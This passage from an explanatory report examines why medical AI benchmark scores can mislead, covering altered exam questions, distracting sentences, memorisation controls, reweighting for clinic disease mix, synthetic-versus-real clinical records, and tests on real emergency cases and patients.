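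The drops are too large to be due to chance, but they don't show that the models had memorised answers, because a model that had never seen MedQA could fail in the same way. The study had no such model for comparison. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, lost the least. They had probably seen as much exam material as the others, so the difference between models seems to reflect reasoning ability more than exposure.

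Newer models still have trouble with this change. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, as one of seven versions of each question. The other six were the original, an open question without options, three versions with the options reordered, unlabelled or relabelled, and one with an instruction to pick the three wrong answers.

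| Model | Right answer replaced | Range over the other six versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 64.1% | 80.8% to 90.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.5% | 81.8% to 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 82.2% to 89.0% |

These models date from 2025, and two of them ran at a low reasoning setting, so current frontier models could do much better. Cocchieri and colleagues also made the replacement in every question. If those replacements were invalid as often as in the sample of 100 that the clinician checked, some of the lost points would come from faulty questions.

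*ReMedQA* combines the seven versions into two scores. The first is the share of questions a model gets right in every version, which was 58.0% for GPT-5 mini. The second is the share on which it gives the same answer every time, right or wrong, which was 62.8%. The first score could not have exceeded 64.1%, the model's score on the hardest version. Most of its shortfall from 100% therefore comes from that one change rather than from answers that vary at random, even though both scores make the model seem unstable.

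The more stable results in *ReMedQA* aren't evidence against memorisation either, because it leaves the patient's story unchanged and, in most versions, keeps the text of the right answer. As with the science questions in *CleanScore*, a model that had memorised the answer would still be able to pick it after the options were relabelled or reordered.

### Adding a distracting sentence

MedDistractQA adds a sentence to a question without changing the original text or options. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a remark with no clinical value that used a term from a wrong option. In one question about a drunk man with slurred speech, the added sentence has his aunt mention a friend who carries candy for low blood sugar. GPT-4o then chose hypoglycaemia over alcohol intoxication.

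Accuracy fell by between 1.3% and 17.9%, depending on the model and the kind of distraction. The average drop was just under 4% for proprietary models and almost 11% for general open models. Reasoning models such as o3 were among the least affected.

Memorisation is an unlikely cause of the drop, because the original wording is still there to trigger recall. If anything, a memorised answer should protect a model from the distraction. The models that did best on ordinary MedQA questions also lost the least, which could reflect either better reasoning or better memory. The drop shows that the new item is harder. Treating the aunt's remark as a clue is a bad habit with real patients but reasonable in an exam, because exam writers rarely include a sentence without a purpose.

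Retesting newer models doesn't settle whether they memorised answers if the new test has the same design gap as earlier ones. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) suggest that failures on altered questions may reflect memorisation. But for MedQA they altered only questions that each model had first answered correctly, so the model's score could fall but not rise.

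### Controls that would separate the causes

The most useful control for all of these studies is to make the same change to newly written, unpublished questions of similar difficulty. If a model loses 20 points on published questions and 19 on new ones, memory explains almost none of the drop. If it loses 20 and 8, memory becomes a serious explanation. A further control for each kind of change can help separate a harder item from an unstable model:

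| Change | Further control | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Brand name for generic name | Swap in another name that is equally common in training text | If the drop disappears, the rarity of brand names caused it |
| Right answer replaced with "none" | Give physicians both versions | If they lose as much as the models, the new item is harder for everyone |
| Distracting sentence | Add a neutral sentence of the same length | If accuracy falls as much, any extra text disturbs the model |
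| Seven versions of one question | Run the original seven times | If the answers vary as much, chance explains the inconsistency |

*CleanScore*'s authors published their new questions after the audit so that others could repeat it, and they advise treating the released questions as used.

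## Measuring how far benchmark cases differ from real patients

Even if a benchmark passes all the earlier checks, its scores can mislead a hospital whose patients differ from the benchmark cases. This difference, called distribution shift, has four parts, and each needs its own measure.

| Part | Example from a benchmark of painful joints | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Which diseases appear, and how often | Half the cases are rare infections, but most of the clinic's patients have gout or arthritis | Compare frequencies with local records or population data |
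| Which patients have them | Nearly all are men of about 50 with no other illness | Compare age, sex, other illnesses and place of care |
| How complete and consistent the record is | Every case includes a joint-fluid result, a test many real patients never have | Count missing, contradictory and irrelevant facts |
| How the text is written | Full sentences instead of "R toe pain x3d" | Train a classifier to tell benchmark cases from real notes |

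These measures show that a difference exists. Finding out how much it matters requires scoring the same systems on both benchmark cases and real records.

### Correcting for disease frequency

Benchmarks rarely match how often diseases occur in clinical practice. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a review of 56 medical benchmarks, found few cases of mental disorders such as depression and anxiety, although these are common. Diagnosing them depends on interviews and life histories, which are hard to turn into standard test items.

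Cases written locally can have the same problem. For *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), 145 Kenyan nurses wrote scenarios from their own work. The test set includes up to 46 scenarios from each of twelve areas of nursing, so neonatal care and adult health have equal weight regardless of how often nurses see them. This is sensible for comparing areas, but the overall average score doesn't predict the average score in a clinic.

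The expected accuracy in a clinic is the sum, over all groups of diseases, of each group's share of patients multiplied by the model's accuracy on that group. Suppose a model is right on 90% of common cases and 50% of rare ones:

- Benchmark with 20% common cases: 0.20 × 90 + 0.80 × 50 = 58%
- Clinic with 95% common cases: 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 88%

The model's accuracy on the benchmark is 30 percentage points lower than its accuracy in the clinic, even if every benchmark case is realistic. Reweighting corrects this by counting each type of case according to its share in the clinic instead of its share in the benchmark.

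The mix of common and rare cases can also change how models rank. A second model that gets 85% of common cases and 70% of rare ones right would score 73% on the benchmark, 15 points above the first model, and 84% in the clinic, about 4 points below it.

Reweighting makes the result less precise. In a benchmark of 400 cases, the clinic estimate depends almost entirely on the 80 common ones, so its margin of error is about 6 points instead of 5. A weighted average also hides failures on rare diseases. If the first model got every rare case wrong, its expected accuracy in the clinic would fall by only 2.5 points. A builder should therefore also report the results for each group separately.

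Averaging over cases rather than diseases can also change the results within a group. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), language models got about 40% of cases right among the less rare of the rare diseases in the study, but their accuracy was only about 10% when every disease counted equally. A few famous textbook diseases supplied many of the cases and most of the correct answers. In the same study, a retrieval system's accuracy fell from 31.4% on the less rare diseases to 25.6% on the rarest when averaged over cases (a drop that could be due to chance), but rose from 12.7% to 23.3% when averaged over diseases.

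### Vignettes weighted by a year of German triage

Reweighting needs to know how many patients each case stands for, which most benchmarks can't supply. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* builds this number into the cases. Its source is 3.2 million assessments from a German on-call service that patients contact by phone, online or in person. The method works like this:

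1. Draw 50,000 assessments at random and group those with similar questions and answers.
2. Keep every group with at least 30 assessments, plus smaller groups made up entirely of emergencies. This left 514 groups, covering 96.8% of the sample.
3. For each group, construct one typical assessment with as many answered questions as possible.
4. Have GPT-4.1 turn it into a vignette, and give the vignette a weight equal to the size of its group.

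Weighted errors can differ even when the error counts are the same. Suppose two triage tools each get 10 of the 514 vignettes wrong. The first tool's errors are on vignettes that stand for 40 patients each, so they represent 400 of the 48,400 assessments, or 0.8%. The second tool's errors are on vignettes that stand for 300 patients each, so they represent 3,000 assessments, or 6.2%. This calculation assumes that a tool would treat everyone in a group as it treats the typical patient, which is doubtful because many groups contain patients with different levels of urgency.

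The weighted vignettes matched the sample well on symptoms, but less well on other features:

| Feature | Original sample | Weighted vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Aged 14 to 49 | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| Aged 9 to 13 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Needs treatment as soon as possible | 43.9% | 50.5% |
| Can wait more than 24 hours | 14.0% | 7.7% |

These differences arise because one patient represents each group. If 60% of a group is female, its single vignette will probably describe a woman, leaving the 40% who are men unrepresented. Reweighting by sex would correct the sex balance but could distort the mix of symptoms and urgency, because each weight represents a pattern of complaints. For the German triage software, the sex imbalance hardly affected urgency. Among vignettes with no sex-specific content, changing the patient's sex altered the result for only three. Other tools may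 be more sensitive to the patient's sex.

The vignettes are also more complete than the records behind them, with 4.3 more answered questions on average than a typical assessment in the same group. In a first review, medical experts found that some vignettes had contradictory timelines and others lacked details such as how an accident happened.

These vignettes show that a set small enough for doctors to review can cover most of the patients who contact a service. But nobody has yet published AI models' scores on them, so we can't yet use them to check whether other benchmarks overstate performance or rank models correctly.

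### Why weights can't make a case less tidy

Reweighting assumes that a model does equally well on benchmark cases and real cases of the same disease. Suppose the model that got 90% of tidy common cases right gets only 75% right when it reads real notes. Its accuracy in the clinic is then about 74% (0.95 × 75 + 0.05 × 50), but the reweighted estimate is still 88%. Reweighting has turned an underestimate, the raw benchmark score of 58%, into an overestimate. It only changes how much each benchmark case counts, so it can't correct this error if none of the cases resembles a hurried, incomplete note.

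Benchmark builders often make cases tidy on purpose. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* left out patients with other major illnesses and included only cases with confirmed diagnoses and complete information. The vignettes in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* came from teaching material, which gives more information than a clinic usually has. Both papers warn that their scores may be too high for this reason.

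Real records can also contain too much information. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identified 145 patients with rare diseases in hospital notes and extracted an average of 128 symptoms and signs for each, at least ten times as many as in earlier test sets. Given these lists, the best of five open models included the right disease among its top ten guesses 40% of the time. Top-ten accuracy was about 35% lower than in an earlier study, but the patients and models also differed, so the extra symptoms and signs may explain only part of the drop.

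A benchmark builder can measure the effect of untidy records by adding faults to tidy ones. May, Greß and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, put a typing error, a contradiction and a missing value into each of 40 invented cancer letters. Comparing scores on the clean and altered letters shows how much these faults matter. To learn how often they occur in real letters, the builder would have to count them in a sample of real records.

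### Training a classifier to find the difference

The builder can train a classifier to tell benchmark cases from real records, as in the earlier test for rewritten text. The classifier can detect differences that nobody thought to count. The closer its AUROC is to 0.5, the more alike the two sets are.

The builder can find where benchmark cases differ from real ones by training three classifiers to tell them apart: one on age, sex and diagnosis, one on a list of the facts in each case, and one on the full text. If they score 0.55, 0.70 and 0.98, most of the detectable difference is in the writing. Comparing notes from two real hospitals gives a baseline, because those differ too. The builder also has to remove trivial clues, such as the blanks that replace names in anonymised records.

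Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, applied this test outside medicine. They generated 3,137 notes modelled on the records of an American agency that helps people with housing. Two classifiers distinguished the synthetic notes from real ones with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.97. Still, a model trained on the synthetic notes to predict a client's most urgent need scored 83% as well on real notes as one trained on real notes. A high AUROC therefore does not prove that a benchmark's scores are wrong.

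The team also measured coverage, the share of real clients who closely resemble at least one synthetic client. Coverage was 4.3% among clients with several notes, but the set had only 54 such synthetic clients, and a random sample of 54 real clients covered just 18.6% of the others. A medical benchmark needs the same comparison with an equal-sized sample of real patients, because any small set of cases will miss most kinds of patient.

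Human readers are a poor substitute for the classifier. In the evaluation of *LusoClin* (2026), a set of synthetic clinical notes in Portuguese, readers classed only 9% of the synthetic notes as real, but they also classed 67% of the genuine notes as synthetic. The second figure is rough because the test had few genuine notes, but it suggests that readers tended to call notes synthetic whether or not they were, so the 9% is weak evidence that they could tell the difference.

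### Seven models on invented and real breast-cancer reports

Few studies score the same systems on both synthetic and real text. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, found that most work on synthetic clinical conversations and messages tests models only on other synthetic text.

In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, Hart and Bergamaschi (2026) describe software that uses a language model to read breast-cancer pathology reports and fill in fields such as tumour site and distance to the edge of the removed tissue. They tested seven models on both 864 synthetic cases and 6,651 fields that experts had annotated in 90 real reports.

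Accuracy on the synthetic cases ranged from 93.8% to 99.0%. On the real reports, the models found 61.8% to 87.7% of the annotated values. The paper calls the difference of 11 to 32 points a "reality gap", but it is a difference between accuracy and recall. The value was absent in 419 of the synthetic cases, and a model earned credit there for leaving the field empty. A model that left every field empty would get 48% accuracy on the synthetic cases and 0% recall on the real reports.

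The fairer comparison is between recall on both sets, which the paper lists as sensitivity for the synthetic cases:

| Model | Synthetic accuracy | Synthetic recall | Real recall | Drop in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.0% | 97.8% | 87.7% | 10.1 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 98.0% | 96.4% | 83.7% | 12.7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 97.2% | 95.1% | 77.6% | 17.5 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.9% | 94.7% | 77.3% | 17.4 points |
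| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 96.0% | 93.3% | 70.4% | 22.9 points |
| Phi-4 14B | 95.0% | 92.0% | 67.3% | 24.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% | 90.2% | 61.8% | 28.4 points |

Using the same metric shrinks the gap by only 1 to 4 points. But the synthetic figures are not entirely reliable. The paper reports 99.0% accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also reports 21 false positives, which alone would put the accuracy below 98%.

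The remaining drop of 10 to 28 points still combines the effect of synthetic text with other differences between the tests. The synthetic examples in the paper are single lines, some with leftover computer code, such as "Tumor Site (Note B): At least:. nan. Found number 8". A real report had about 74 annotated fields, and the software first had to find the right passage for each. The mix of fields may also have differed, and any annotation errors would count against the models. Researchers could isolate the effect of the text by testing the same models on the 90 real reports and on tidy rewrites of them.

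The seven models ranked in the same order on both sets. Chance would produce that only once in 5,040 times, so the synthetic test did identify the better models for this task. But it understated the differences between them, with the best and worst models 7.6 points apart in recall on the synthetic cases and 25.9 on the real reports. A hospital that relied on the synthetic scores might choose Llama because it runs on the hospital's own computers, expecting it to miss 10% of the values, and then find that it missed 38%.

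All 90 reports came from one institution, and the models are now old. Newer ones might have a smaller gap.

### When the ranking changes on real laboratory reports

Rankings on standardised cases don't always carry over to real ones. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on 852 standardised scenarios and 365 cases built from real, anonymised laboratory reports. The scenarios stated the clinical question and supplied the information needed to answer it. The laboratory cases gave the full report and little else, so the system had to recognise the problem itself.

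Systems earned between 0.292 and 0.658 of the available points on the scenarios, and between 0.182 and 0.447 on the laboratory cases, which used real reports. Eight systems scored lower on the laboratory cases. Qwen3.8-Max fell from third place to ninth, while OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, rose from seventh to first, with its score rising from 0.363 to 0.447.

The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.19. With only ten systems, the 95% interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or even negative. The scoring differed as well. On the laboratory cases, the systems earned 77% of the points for picking out relevant information but only 17% for matching it to evidence, which required them to state the applicable rule and name a source. A system that understood the report but cited nothing would lose those points. A ranking on tidy scenarios may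 therefore not hold for a different task with real data, but the study doesn't establish that the data caused the change.

### A model reads 76 real emergency records

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) is the best-known test on real records. It used 76 cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model received text straight from the record, whereas a simulator supplied the findings in MAI-DxO's emergency cases. The researchers also had the actual triage notes, which could only be partly reconstructed for HINDAUDIT.

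OpenAI's o1 (now an old model) and two experienced physicians read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses at each of three stages. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing where each list came from. The table shows how often a list contained the right diagnosis or a very close one.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
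| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The earlier preview version of o1 scored 88.6% by the same standard on 70 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. That is 7 points above the result at admission, but the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points. The gap at triage is 21.5 points, which is too large to be due to chance, but a triage note contains far less information than a published case. Different patients and a different version of the model complicate both comparisons. Brodeur and colleagues warn that cleaned-up cases may overstate performance on messy data. This is plausible, but their study doesn't measure by how much.

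Real records also contain hints about the diagnosis. According to the methods in the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the triage data included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later notes included the doctors' own reasoning and plans. That is fair when testing second opinions, because a model used that way would see the same notes. But the 81.6% doesn't show how well o1 would do before any doctor had assessed the patient.

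The sample also left out everyone the hospital sent home, so, like SDBench's NEJM cases, it can't measure false alarms in healthy people. The records were short too, and Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* that the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

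The study makes it unlikely that o1 succeeded on published cases only because their text was tidy. o1 also outperformed GPT-4o on the real records, as newer models generally outperform older ones on benchmarks. But two models are too few to test whether a benchmark's ranking holds on real records, and at admission o1 led the better physician by only 2.7 points.

### What remains when the patient types the question

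Even real records are accounts written by medical staff. When patients use a model themselves, their questions and decisions add another difference. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* uses data from a randomised trial to split the resulting loss of accuracy into steps. The figures show how often the models, or in the last row the people using them, identified the right condition.

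| Test | Accuracy | Loss from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete case written by doctors | 95% | n/a |
| Single message written by users | 83% | 12 points |
| Conversation with users | 64% | 19 points |
| Users' own conclusions after using the model | 34% | 30 points |

The sizes of the first two losses depend partly on the order of the steps, and other trials could divide the total differently. A benchmark can reproduce those steps by using patients' own messages and conversations. The last 30 points depend on what people do with the answers, and measuring that requires a study with real users.

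Researchers have begun testing medical AI with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, which questioned patients with urgent complaints by text chat at a primary care clinic. Its lists of possible diagnoses and its treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although it had no access to the patients' records. This was a feasibility study at one clinic, so larger comparisons are still needed to establish how AMIE's performance with real patients relates to its benchmark scores.
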